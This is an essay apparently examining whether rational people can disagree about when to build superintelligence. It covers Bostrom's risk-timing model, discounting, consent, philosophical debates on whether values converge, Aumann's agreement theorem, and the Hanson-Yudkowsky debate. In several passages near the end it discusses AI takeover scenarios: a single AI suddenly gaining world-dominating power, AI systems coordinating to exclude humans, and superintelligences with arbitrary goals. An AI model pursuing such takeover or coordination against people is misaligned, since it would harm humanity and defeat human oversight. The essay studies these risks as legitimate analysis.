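For someone like Nadia, discounting mainly reduces the gain from a successful launch. At a 3% discount rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years has a present value of about 33 years, and one of 40 years has a present value of about 18. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to 44%. Discounting also lengthens the best delay. In Bostrom's undiscounted model, an immediate launch is best if the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, but with a 3% discount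 rate the best delay is 29 years.

Discounting can have the opposite effect on people who count future generations. Someone who accepts Nadia and Owen's forecasts, expects the population to stay the same size, and weights every generation equally except for a 3% annual discount would place about 45% of the future's total weight on the next 20 years. This person should build now if superintelligence would make life more than a quarter better, because waiting would give up 20 years of better life to protect later centuries that hardly count. Without the discount, the same person should wait no matter how good life would become.

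Bostrom finds a similar reversal among people who give weight only to people alive today. Impatience makes them want a later launch if all they gain is a longer life, but an earlier one if life after the launch would be far better. So we can't predict from someone's discount rate alone whether they will want to speed AI up or slow it down.

### Diminishing returns and dislike of risk

Bostrom points out that few people would bet their life on a coin toss, even if winning would double their remaining years. One reason may be that each extra year is worth less to them than the one before. When he adds this to his model, using a typical estimate from health economics, the best delays grow only modestly. For a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, in a version with a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, the delay rises from 6.7 years to 8.4, which still leaves a risk of about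 21% at launch.

Diminishing returns matter more when the potential gain from AI is wealth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, models this case. A planner decides how many years to run an AI system that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. In Bostrom's summary, the best number of years depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

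For example, suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year with a 1% annual risk of extinction, and that society can stop at any time and keep what it has gained. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's. Lena's utility from being alive is 6 + ln c, while Sam's is 7 − 1/c, and both give extinction a utility of 0. Today, when c is 1, they both have a utility of 6 and place the same value on a small increase in consumption. But as consumption grows, Lena's utility rises without limit, while Sam's can never exceed 7.

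Lena and Sam each look for the stopping time T that maximizes their utility after T years multiplied by the chance of surviving that long, which is e^(−0.01T). Lena should run the AI for 40 years, when consumption is 55 times today's level and the accumulated risk of extinction is 33%. Sam should stop after about four and a half years, when consumption has grown by 57% and the accumulated risk is about 4%. Their stopping times differ only because they differ in how much they would enjoy being very rich, since they agree about how AI would affect growth and extinction and about how good life is now.

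Jones also considered AI that reduces mortality, and according to Bostrom this greatly increases the total risk worth taking. Someone who already has plenty of money may gain little from more of it but still want another 50 years of life. This helps explain why Bostrom's own thresholds are so high, since the benefit in his model is longer life rather than more money.

### What counts as a gain or a loss

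Bostrom's figures depend on people wanting to live for centuries. He accepts that anyone who thinks about seventy years are enough for a full life should want a much later launch, but he rejects that view. He suspects that people who don't want a very long life are thinking of the illness and loneliness of old age, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

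A commenter asked what would follow if extra years had no value. We can answer this with Bostrom's formula by setting m1 equal to m0, so that only the quality of life can change. Someone who expected life to become twice as good would accept a risk of up to 50%, and someone who expected no improvement would accept none.

Other commenters objected that death isn't the worst thing that could happen. One feared that powerful people would align AI systems to themselves and keep everybody else in permanent servitude. If a catastrophe meant 1,400 years of misery, each as bad as a normal year is good, the limit in Bostrom's simplest model would be about 49% rather than 97%. People who give extra weight to preventing suffering would set it lower still.

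A catastrophe might also leave a civilisation of AI systems behind, and people disagree about whether that would make up for the loss of humanity. Matthew Barnett, whose case for acceleration counts only people now living, has also questioned whether a future run by AI systems would be worth less than one run by humans. If AI killed the people now living, they would gain nothing from such successors, so the point adds little to Barnett's main argument. It is more a reply to people like Owen, who assume a world without humans would be worthless.

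Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, finds this line of thought alarming. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AI systems and might risk human extinction to bring it about. (Utilitarians believe that the best action is the one that produces the most wellbeing, no matter who has it.)

The effect on the decision can be large. Suppose Owen came to think an AI civilisation would be worth 90% as much as a human one. Instead of comparing 90% with 98%, he would now compare 99% with 99.8%. If a 20-year wait would reduce the value of the future by even 1% for some other reason, such as a greater chance of war, he should build now. If he thought AI successors were worth exactly as much as humans, the risk of extinction would not affect his calculation.

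Some of the dispute about whether AI should replace humans is factual. A utilitarian who thought machines could never be conscious would see no value in a world containing only machines, because nothing in it could be happy. But two people might agree that AI systems could be happy and still disagree about letting them replace us, because one cares about human beings in particular and the other about happiness wherever it occurs. Pointing out that utilitarianism could lead to human extinction will not persuade someone who is willing to accept that conclusion. An unwelcome conclusion doesn't refute a principle by itself, since impartial concern for wellbeing was once unwelcome to slave owners. Even a utilitarian, though, has to count eight billion deaths as a terrible loss.

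### Who may take the risk

People who agree about every probability and the value of every outcome can still disagree about who has the right to decide. Häggström's most important objection to Bostrom is about this right. He wants informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which even he might find excessive. Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, he complains, and he finds the omission shockingly elitist.

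Häggström also denies that most people want what the model assumes they want. He suggests that an average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would probably not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%, and would find the question absurd. Bostrom discusses people's concern for their families but thinks it roughly cancels out, since the young worry about their parents as the old worry about their grandchildren. Häggström replies that this still leaves out future generations, whom he cares about himself. He considers it paternalistic to claim that people are confused and would really prefer Bostrom's bargain, and he rejects such paternalism when the bargain carries a 95% chance that everyone dies.

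In reply to similar complaints from commenters on the forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or say that he endorses it all things considered. He sees it as one voice in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories share influence over a decision, and he thinks it is worth working out what each implies. He also said it would be misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable". The figure is only the level of risk below which launching would raise life expectancy under the assumptions of his simplest model, which ignores many other things that matter.

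On who should decide, Bostrom pointed out that a surgical patient makes the final choice but can still benefit from someone else's analysis of the risks. He expects the actual decision about superintelligence to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. He thinks the useful question is how people with various interests and values might want to nudge the outcome.

This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't meet Häggström's demand. In ordinary surgery, only the patient risks dying, and the patient has agreed to the operation. If a company launches superintelligence, everyone else bears the risk too, including people who refused. Showing that the launch would probably benefit them isn't enough for someone who thinks their consent is required.

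Another commenter imagined giving 3% of humanity an extra 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97%. The simplest model treats this as equivalent to a gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. Most people would find the killing monstrous, but the commenter argued that it is better than the gamble for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the survivors could have children. Bostrom replied that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same. He added that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had an equal chance.

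The distinction between killing people and letting them die also affects who needs to consent. Häggström wants the world's agreement before anyone builds superintelligence. But the people who would die of curable diseases during a long pause haven't agreed to wait. Someone who thinks causing a death is much worse than failing to prevent one can require consent for building but not for pausing, while someone who sees no difference would have to require it for both.

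## Would fully rational people end up with the same values?

Nadia, who counts only the life-years of people now living, would build superintelligence now, while Owen, who counts only humanity's survival, would wait 20 years. Both are rational according to the argument from values, because its third premise is that reason doesn't determine a person's values. Some philosophers think reason does determine them. If perfect reasoning would lead everyone to the same values, at least one of these two has reasoned imperfectly.

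### Hume and the scratched finger

David Hume defended an extreme form of the view that rational people can have different values in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. He thought the same of a man who accepts his own ruin to spare a stranger the slightest discomfort, so he wasn't defending selfishness.

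Hume argued that we can use reasoning only to learn how ideas are related, as in mathematics, or what causes what. Neither kind of knowledge motivates a person who doesn't care about the results. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and the arithmetic alone would never make him pay them. Hume also argued that desires and emotions, such as thirst and anger, can't be true or false because, unlike beliefs, they don't represent anything.

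Hume did allow that we may loosely call a desire unreasonable in two situations. A person may want something because of a false belief, as when he longs for a fruit he wrongly thinks delicious, or he may choose means that won't achieve his end. He thought the error in both cases was really one of judgement, and that the desire goes away when the person sees the error.

Much of what people want from AI policy is open to this kind of criticism. Someone who supports a pause only because he thinks it will make AI safer should stop supporting it if he learns that it won't. On Hume's view, only the values that remain after people correct all such errors are beyond rational criticism.

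Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons*, built a more careful theory on Hume's. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from their existing motivations could lead them to do it. These motivations include loyalties, projects and emotional habits as well as desires. False beliefs don't create reasons. A man who wants a gin and tonic, and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin, has no reason to drink the petrol. Deliberation can also change what someone wants, for example when they imagine an outcome in detail and lose the desire for it.

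Williams discusses Owen Wingrave, a young man in a Henry James story whose family insists that he join the army because all his male ancestors did. Wingrave hates everything about military life. His family could say that he has a reason to enlist regardless of what he wants. Williams replies that a reason must be something a person could act on, and that family honour could move Wingrave only if he came to believe it was a reason. Stirring speeches might produce that belief, but the family's claim requires that he could reach it by reasoning correctly. Williams thinks such reasoning would have to start from something Wingrave already cares about. If it could succeed, Wingrave already has a reason in Williams's sense. If it couldn't, Williams thinks it is "bluff" to call him irrational, though critics may still call him selfish or cruel.

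Suppose someone tells Nadia that she is irrational to ignore future generations. On Williams's account, this is true only if her own commitments could lead her to care about them. For example, she might be a scientist who hopes that somebody will finish her work in 200 years, and an argument could start from that hope. If she has no such commitment, ignoring future generations may be immoral, but it isn't irrational. Other people often won't be able to tell whether her commitments could lead her to care, especially as Williams saw no sharp boundary between rational thought and conversion.

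A rationalist can object that Williams assumes what he is trying to prove. If reasoning can show someone that an end is worth pursuing, much as it can show that a theorem is true, that reasoning needn't start from anything the person already wants.

### Pain on a future Tuesday

Derek Parfit tried to refute Hume with an example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, although when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone. He has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays, and he may be excellent at planning. Parfit still thought the preference was irrational. If he was right, a desire can be irrational even when it doesn't depend on a false belief.

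Sharon Street replied in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) summarizes her reply before objecting to it. Street points out that if the man's attitude changes every Tuesday, his earlier and later selves are in conflict. On Monday he books a painful operation for Tuesday to avoid a slight ache on Wednesday, and when Tuesday comes he tries to cancel the operation. It is almost as if another person took over his body once a week, so part of what disturbs us may be the cruelty of making that person suffer.

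Street also considers a man she calls Indy, who is still indifferent to pain when Tuesday arrives. Each Tuesday he is detached from it, like a Buddhist monk on hot coals, and doesn't suffer in the ordinary way, so scheduling his operations for Tuesdays looks quite sensible.

Chappell objects that Indy cares about suffering and merely happens not to suffer on Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him. Chappell therefore offers him a choice between moderate suffering on a Wednesday and intense suffering on a Tuesday that he has been tricked into thinking is a Wednesday, so that he doesn't become detached. If Indy chooses the Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays as such. If he chooses the Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man.

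Chappell isolates the odd preference well, but the verdict on it still rests on an intuition that Street need not share. Her own position has an unappealing implication, though. She thinks that what a person has reason to do depends on the values they start from, and she accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula could have conclusive reason to torture people for fun.

Critics might compare some values in the AI debate to the man's indifference, and say that Nadia makes a person's importance depend on a date of birth, which is as arbitrary as a day of the week. But Nadia may not care about dates themselves. She may think that death harms the person who dies, while never coming into existence harms nobody. The date coincides with that difference, as Tuesday coincides with Indy's detachment. Pure time preference is closer to Parfit's example, because it depends on timing alone. But even if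 Parfit's argument showed that pure time preference was irrational, Nadia and Owen would still disagree, since neither discounts the future.

### Arguments for convergence

Excluding a few strange preferences would still leave rational people plenty of room to differ. Some philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant want to show more, that anyone who reasons at all is committed to morality. Christine Korsgaard's version starts from the human ability to step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, a question that a person needs a reason to answer. Korsgaard thinks a desire becomes a reason only when the person endorses it in light of how they see themselves, perhaps as a mother, a doctor or someone looking after their own interests.

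People can give up many of these identities, but a person with none would have no reason to do anything. People need some identity because they are human. Korsgaard therefore concludes that anyone who acts for reasons must value their own humanity as the source of those reasons.

An egoist could accept all this and reply that her humanity matters to her and yours matters to you. Korsgaard admits that consistency alone can't refute the egoist. She therefore draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a purely private language. She argues that reasons are no more private than meanings, so other people's reasons can be reasons for us too. This step is open to doubt, because a chess player can understand why her opponent wants to trap her king without having any reason to help.

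If Korsgaard is right, anyone who would sacrifice the world to save a finger is making a mistake. Nadia may not be mistaken, because valuing the humanity of everyone who exists doesn't settle whether it matters that more people come to exist. Owen would probably have to give living people some weight in their own right. Beyond that, Korsgaard says little about exactly which obligations people have or how to choose between them when they conflict.

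Michael Smith's claim in *The Moral Problem* (1994) bears more directly on Nadia and Owen. Smith argued that something is desirable in itself only if everyone would want it once their desires were immune to reasoned criticism. He expected people to agree under those conditions. They would correct their false beliefs, imagine outcomes vividly, and make their desires more general and coherent. As they argued, their beliefs about what was desirable would converge, and their desires would change to match.

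Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, argued that Smith had justified neither the claim that reasons require this convergence nor the claim that we should expect it. Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, gave further grounds for pessimism about convergence.

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) now agrees that the argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who are thinly disguised versions of Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each carefully considers the other's premises and finds satisfying grounds to reject them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, while Shcanlon concludes that morality rests on principles people could agree to. To say which of them began from credible premises, we would need to know what is really desirable. But Smith's theory defined the desirable as whatever ideal reasoners would agree to want, so we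 can't use it to pick out the ideal reasoners.

Smith has replaced the argument with another. He says that some agents, like some parasites, are better examples of their kind than others. A good parasite feeds well off its host, and an ideal agent reliably does what it has most reason to do. If reason required only coherent desires, an agent's success would be fragile, because its later self or other agents might get in its way. Smith concludes that ideal agents must want everybody to be able to learn about the world and satisfy their desires, and must want not to interfere when anybody exercises that ability. People who lack these two desires are open to reasoned criticism.

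The new argument avoids the circularity of the old one, but a selfish person could ask why she should care about being a good example of an agent. Smith also has to assume that ideal agents live among other ideal agents, whereas in the actual world someone who never interferes with others may lose to someone who does.

Even if Smith is right, people could have both desires and weigh them differently. On Nadia and Owen's forecasts, building is better than waiting only if humanity's future is worth less than about 5,150 years of life for each person now alive. Someone who values that future at 4,000 years should therefore build, while someone who values it at 6,000 should wait. To guarantee agreement, rationality would have to require people to weigh present lives against the future in a quite precise ratio, as well as to care about both. Neither Korsgaard nor Smith comes close to showing that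 it does. The argument from values therefore holds even if some ultimate ends are irrational.

### What a lasting difference would show

Suppose the strongest form of rationalism is true, and every fully rational person would hold the same values. If Nadia and Owen still have different values after years of honest discussion, at least one of them must have fallen short of full rationality, but their disagreement alone wouldn't show whether it was Nadia, Owen or both.

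Suppose that Nadia and Owen each have an 80% chance of reasoning their way to the right values, independently of each other, and that people who go wrong never make the same mistake. If they then discover that they disagree, they can't both be right. Either only Nadia is right (initially 16% likely), only Owen is (16%) or neither is (4%). Each now has a 16/36 chance of being right, or about 44%, so both should lower their confidence equally.

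To blame Owen in particular, Nadia would need a separate reason to think he is less reliable than she is. If her chance of success had been 90% and his 60%, their disagreement would lower hers to about 78% and his to about 13%. But she can't use his conclusion as proof that he is unreliable, since he could say the same about hers.

The accusation would also be milder than it sounds. Smith notes that his standard of reasoned criticism covers more than what people ordinarily call irrationality, because it requires knowing which means lead to which ends. Someone could think carefully about all the available evidence and still not meet that standard.

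If Hume, Williams or Street is right, a lasting difference in ultimate values between two people isn't by itself evidence that either has reasoned badly. One of them may still have done so, but a critic would have to find the mistake to show it.

### Intelligent machines and intelligent people

One of the best-known arguments for worrying about AI depends on a similar separation of intelligence from goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls it the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A superintelligence might want only to calculate the digits of pi or count the grains of sand on a beach. If the thesis is right, we can't rely on Carl Franzen's hope that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence.

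Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong argues for a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it for something more demanding. Parfit's man could be a brilliant planner even if his attitude to Tuesdays is irrational. Even if some moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, a superb planner might lack the ability to understand them.

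So a person can accept the orthogonality thesis and still hold that fully rational people would share values. To be consistent, though, they should judge machines by the same standard. If a human who cares nothing for others is irrational, so is an AI system that cares only about paperclips, however good it is at making them.

One can also expect human values to turn out similar for reasons unrelated to rationality. Bostrom describes human minds as a small cluster among all possible minds. The brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill were almost identical compared with the minds an engineer might build. People share an evolutionary history that gives them reasons to care about children, food and company, and a machine need not share that history or those reasons. However, this supports only a rough resemblance, and two people who both love their children could still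 have very different risk thresholds.

Someone who accepts the thesis for machines can't consistently argue that an opponent is too clever to disagree sincerely about ultimate values. If great intelligence doesn't guarantee good values in a machine, it can't by itself guarantee them in a person. Anyone who thinks Nadia would care about future generations if she were clever enough needs a further argument, based on human nature or a richer account of reason.

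Bostrom makes a related point about people who resist a new technology. Their resistance often dismays enthusiasts, he writes, but it may not come from ignorance or irrationality. The Luddite weavers expected mechanised looms to make their skills worthless, and may have had good reasons to oppose the looms even though they made textile production more efficient.

### Values that people have not settled

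Unlike most people, Nadia and Owen know exactly what they value. Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those goals are. Sometimes people change their final goals on purpose. A man who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to love it for its own sake.

If deliberation can create and remove desires, as Williams thought, there may be no fixed answer to what someone would value after ideal reflection. The result could depend on which arguments they heard first, or which outcomes they imagined most vividly. A person who says today that only those alive now matter may be reporting a settled value, or may have barely thought about it.

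History offers some evidence about whether reflection leads people to the same values, but it is hard to interpret. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the views of Robin Hanson, an economist who thinks fear of AI systems resembles prejudice against outsiders. Hanson argues that human values have changed dramatically over time, mainly through competition, chance, and economic and technological change rather than through reasoning. He expects this to continue with or without AI.

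Carlsmith explores this question by imagining a conversation with Aristotle, who defended slavery. On one traditional view, Aristotle would come to agree that slavery is wrong if we explained why, so if he had somehow prevented its abolition, he would have made a mistake by his own standards. If Hanson is right, Aristotle might understand every argument and still be horrified by modern values. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be on reflection, but nobody can test this.

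Being glad that values changed doesn't help us tell whether fully rational people would end up with the same ones. Carlsmith points out that almost all people, whatever values history leaves them with, will be glad they didn't end up with different ones. Even people who wanted to maximise suffering would be pleased that nobody had stopped their values from spreading. Living people might agree because they grew up under the same influences, so their agreement is also weak evidence of convergence.

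Carlsmith also separates whether people would converge from how much any remaining difference would matter. Suppose one person wants the highest possible average happiness and another wants the highest possible total. Both would support a cure for malaria. But if each could direct a superintelligence to reshape the galaxy, the first might want a small population of extremely happy people, while the second might want trillions of moderately happy ones. Their values could be close enough for them to agree about most of today's policies, yet each could find the other's preferred future disappointing, or worse. Carlsmith leaves open how often small differences would have such large effects.

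People who are unsure of their values still have to decide what to do about AI, and someone who leans strongly towards Nadia's values could still side with Owen. Suppose she is unsure whether to accept Nadia's view or one on which humanity's future is worth 20,000 years of life for each person now alive. If she weights each view by how likely she thinks she is to accept it on reflection, she should wait whenever she gives the second more than about a 26% chance, because 26% of 20,000 is just over 5,150.

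But averaging gives great influence to whichever view puts the most at stake. If the second view valued the future at 20 million years per person, a chance of less than a tenth of one percent that it was right would be enough to decide the matter. Someone who finds that unreasonable might prefer a compromise like Bostrom's moral parliament, in which a theory can't control the decision just because it assigns larger values. They might also want time to think. Extinction would end everyone's chance to work out what they value, but people who died of ordinary diseases during the wait would lose that chance too.

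## Can rational people disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is?

Nadia and Owen shared every forecast, but most people who argue about AI don't. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, while Ege Erdil puts it at around 20%. Their values shouldn't affect these numbers, because wanting something to happen doesn't make it more likely. Yet they have heard each other's arguments at length and still disagree. A well-known theorem makes this surprising if both are rational.

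### Why people with the same prior must agree

Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for a claim are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. This holds even if they have different information, because each person can infer something about the other's information from the other's probability.

Suppose Maya and Felix both start out thinking that an AI system is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, which is odds of 1:1. To update on new evidence, they multiply the odds by the probability of the evidence if the system is dangerous, divided by its probability if the system is safe. Maya runs a test whose result is four times as likely if the system is dangerous, so her odds become 4:1, an 80% probability of danger. Felix runs an unrelated test whose result is twice as likely if the system is safe,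 so his odds become 1:2, or about 33%.

They then tell each other only their percentages. Each knows where the other started, so each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. Both multiply the starting odds of 1:1 by 4 and by 1/2, get 2:1, and settle on 67%. Averaging their percentages would give about 57%. If both tests had given results four times as likely under danger, Maya and Felix would each have announced 80% and then moved up to 94%.

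Two people may have to exchange estimates more than once before they agree. Aumann imagines two people who each toss a coin of unknown bias four times in private, then announce how likely they think heads is on the next toss. One has seen three heads and says two-thirds, while the other has seen one head and says one-third. But a person who had tossed the coin only once and seen heads would also say two-thirds, so neither knows how much evidence the other has. They keep revising and announcing their numbers, and the theorem implies that they will do so until the numbers match.

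Something is "common knowledge" between two people when both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on. Aumann gives an example that shows why this matters. Suppose a machine picks a number from 1 to 4, all equally likely, and the claim is that it picked 1 or 4. It has picked 1. Maya learns whether the number is in the lower or the upper pair, so she knows it is 1 or 2 and gives the claim a probability of 1/2. Felix learns only whether the number is 4, so he knows it is 1, 2 or 3 and gives the claim a probability of 1/3.

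Each can work out the other's probability, yet their probabilities differ. This is possible because Felix's probability isn't common knowledge. Felix thinks the number might be 3, and if it were, Maya would know only that it was 3 or 4, so she couldn't tell whether Felix's probability was 1/3 or 1.

Aumann's example ends there, but we can extend it by having Maya and Felix share their probabilities. Felix announces 1/3, so everyone learns that the number isn't 4. If it were 3, Maya would now know that and lower her probability to zero. Instead she repeats that it is 1/2. From this repetition, Felix concludes that the number must be 1 or 2, and he moves to 1/2 as well.

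The general proof starts with all the possibilities that Maya and Felix's common knowledge leaves open. Maya's private information divides these possibilities into groups, and she knows which group contains the truth. If her probability for the claim is common knowledge, it must be the same in every group. The probability of the claim given all the open possibilities is an average of her probabilities in the groups, so it equals that same number. The same reasoning works for Felix, although his information divides the possibilities differently. Since they share a prior, the claim has only one probability given those possibilities, so their two numbers must be equal.

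Kokotajlo and Erdil have publicly stated their estimates and still disagree, so at least one of the assumptions of Aumann's theorem must not hold for them. Aumann noticed that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly, and he suggested that they may have different priors or that each may suspect the other of systematic bias in handling the evidence.

### When people know each other's decisions

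People often know what others have decided about AI without knowing their probabilities. In the 1980s Jonathan Cave and Michael Bacharach independently extended Aumann's theorem to decisions. Samet (2010), in *Agreeing to disagree*, explains that they considered "like-minded" people, who would make the same decision if they had the same information. They also relied on Savage's sure-thing principle. In Savage's example, a businessman would buy a property if he knew the Democrat would win the next presidential election, and also if he knew the Republican would. He should therefore buy it without waiting for the result. Cave and Bacharach concluded that when like-minded people's decisions are common knowledge, the decisions must be the same.

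Moses and Nachum later found a flaw in the reasoning. The sure-thing principle compares what someone would do if she knew less with what she would do if she knew more. But in Aumann's model, a person who doesn't know a fact always knows that she doesn't know it. When she learns the fact, she loses that other piece of knowledge, so she never simply knows more than before. Samet avoids the problem by comparing two people at the same moment. In his example, Alice and Bob are detectives who trained at the same academy and collected the same evidence in a murder case, but Alice kept working every night after Bob went home. Bob knows that she has all his evidence and uses the same methods, so if he learns her decision, he should adopt it. Aumann and Hart propose their own fix in *Agreeing on Decisions*.

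Bob can follow Alice only because they want the same thing. *The impossibility of agreeing to disagree* (Samet, 2022) gives the example of two doctors who care only about the patient's interests, and Samet calls shared interests essential to the inference.

Ruth and Tom, whose risk thresholds are 80% and 1%, don't meet this condition. Suppose Tom learns that Ruth has studied all his evidence and more, and would build the AI system. He can infer from her decision that she puts the probability of catastrophe below 80%, but he would build the system only if he put it below 1%. If they both put it at 10%, they can know everything about each other's decisions and reasons and still decide differently.

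Ruth's and Tom's values don't justify a disagreement about the probability of an AI catastrophe itself. If Ruth said 10% and Tom said 40%, Aumann's theorem would apply to them as much as to anyone.

### Are most disagreements honest?

The economists Cowen and Hanson (2004) use this theory in *Are Disagreements Honest?* to criticise most real-world factual disagreements. They argue that relaxing many of Aumann's assumptions makes little difference. People who are only nearly sure of each other's opinions should still nearly agree. People with biases should too, as long as they can suspect those biases and correct for them, as a sensible chief executive does when she knows that some of her staff exaggerate.

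Cowen and Hanson also describe a sign, which anyone can check, that people aren't making full use of each other's opinions. John and Mary see a car speeding away. John guesses that it is six years old, and Mary, having heard him, guesses three. If both make full use of what the other says, Mary shouldn't be able to predict whether John's next guess will be above or below hers. In practice she usually can, because John will probably still say more than three. Anyone who has followed Kokotajlo and Erdil could make the same kind of prediction about their next estimates.

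Cowen and Hanson point out that academics who know the theorem still disagree, even with one another, so disagreement probably isn't just due to people not having heard of it. They think the main cause is that people believe from the start that they reason better than others. In one survey they cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Someone's first opinion on a subject may depend on their mood or on how the subject came up, and a person who trusts their own judgement too much will then hold on to that opinion.

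Cowen and Hanson call a disagreement "honest" if the people involved keep to the standards of rationality that they apply to others. People readily criticise a manager who trusts his own judgement on an engineering question over that of better-qualified staff. They violate their own standards if they prefer their own opinions to those of equally able opponents without evidence that they themselves reason better. Cowen and Hanson tentatively conclude that most disagreements are dishonest in this sense, usually because people deceive themselves.

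The paper doesn't conclude that most disagreements are irrational. That would depend on which differences between priors are rational, and the paper leaves that question open as too controversial to settle. It also allows for honest disagreements about values. Citing it as proof that people who disagree about AI must be irrational therefore overstates its claim.

Cowen and Hanson think honest truth-seekers are rare. If one person in ten thousand were an honest truth-seeker who understood the theory, and two billion people each had a hundred long conversations with random others, about a thousand pairs of these truth-seekers should have met, recognised each other and stopped disagreeing, except perhaps about values and a few other matters. Cowen and Hanson know of no such pairs, apart from possible cases among cult members and devoted fans. But two people who quietly agree don't attract much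 attention, so the absence of famous examples is weak evidence that truth-seekers are rare.

A disagreement can also last because one person honestly misjudges the other. A commenter on the online essay *Disagreement comes from the dark world* pointed out that if I wrongly believe you are trying to deceive me, we won't converge even though we are both honest. In the experimental study *Diverging Opinions* (2012), people discounted information they had to infer from others' actions, but not information they received directly. They seem to have been too sceptical of other people's decision-making. Many people have a better reason to be sceptical of warnings from AI companies, which they suspect of exaggerating to raise their valuations.

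A blog post on Econlib (2008) suggests testing whether a disagreement comes from a difference in information by asking your opponent what you would conclude if you had seen and read everything they have. The writer's impression is that nine times out of ten, a well-informed friend will admit that you would still disagree. If the friend insists that you would change your mind, and you trust them, you have a reason to change it immediately.

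### Hanson and Yudkowsky on a sudden takeoff

Cowen and Hanson thank Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others, for comments on their paper. Four years later, from June to December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky had a public disagreement of the kind the paper criticises. They argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether a single AI could suddenly become powerful enough to take over the world.

Hanson saw less than a 1% chance that a hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He first took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%, but Yudkowsky said it was over 70% for the coming century. Moving from 1% to 70% would take evidence about 230 times as likely if the event were coming as if it weren't. One reader objected that even 0.1% would be an unacceptable risk, so the size of the gap hardly mattered. Someone who would not accept even a 0.1% risk could agree, but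 someone who would accept a 20% risk would need to know which estimate was closer to the truth.

Hanson guessed that an economy run by machine minds might take between a week and a month to double in size. But he expected many such minds to grow more productive together, while Yudkowsky thought one of them might far surpass everyone else.

In December each tried to explain why they still disagreed. Yudkowsky, in *True Sources of Disagreement*, guessed that the main cause was Hanson's habit of treating minds as black boxes. In Hanson's models, machine minds resemble human workers but are cheaper and more numerous. Yudkowsky wanted to look inside and ask what would happen if an AI could enlarge its own brain or rewrite its software. He noted that a chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of a human's, but four chimpanzees can't do the work of one person. He also thought that a brain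 might in principle run a million times faster than ours.

Hanson replied that every useful model leaves out most of the world, and that the skill is knowing which omissions will mislead. Economists already model products that improve, he argued, and an AI's mind could be one of those products. Their debate was about how easily an AI could improve its own mind and how much it would gain. Hanson also gave weight to the thousands of specialists who had tested models of economic growth over decades. Yudkowsky answered that these specialists had studied only humans, so their experience might not apply to AI.

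Hanson and Yudkowsky considered asking an outside economist to judge, but they also disagreed about whom to trust. Hanson proposed a colleague, Garrett Jones. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether Jones had already discussed the issue with Hanson, because he thought a referee who had heard only one side would be a poor choice.

They also disagreed about what would happen to people. Hanson expected existing laws to keep protecting humans, because AI systems would need the same laws to protect themselves from one another. Yudkowsky expected the AI systems to coordinate and exclude humans. He suspected that feelings were influencing Hanson, who had described the plan to build a safe and very powerful AI as "total war", but admitted that Hanson could suspect the same of him.

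Yudkowsky also used a coin to explain how two people who know Aumann's theorem can fail to agree. Suppose Maya has evidence that a hidden coin landed heads, and puts the probability at 80%, or odds of 4:1. She tells Felix, who replies that he now puts it at 25%, or 1:3. If he counted her evidence as the full 4:1, his own must favour tails by 12:1, and she should accept his answer. But perhaps he thinks she overrates her evidence and counted it as only 2:1. His own evidence then favours tails by only 6:1. If Maya is sure that hers deserves the full 4:1, she will combine the two and put the probability of heads at 40%.

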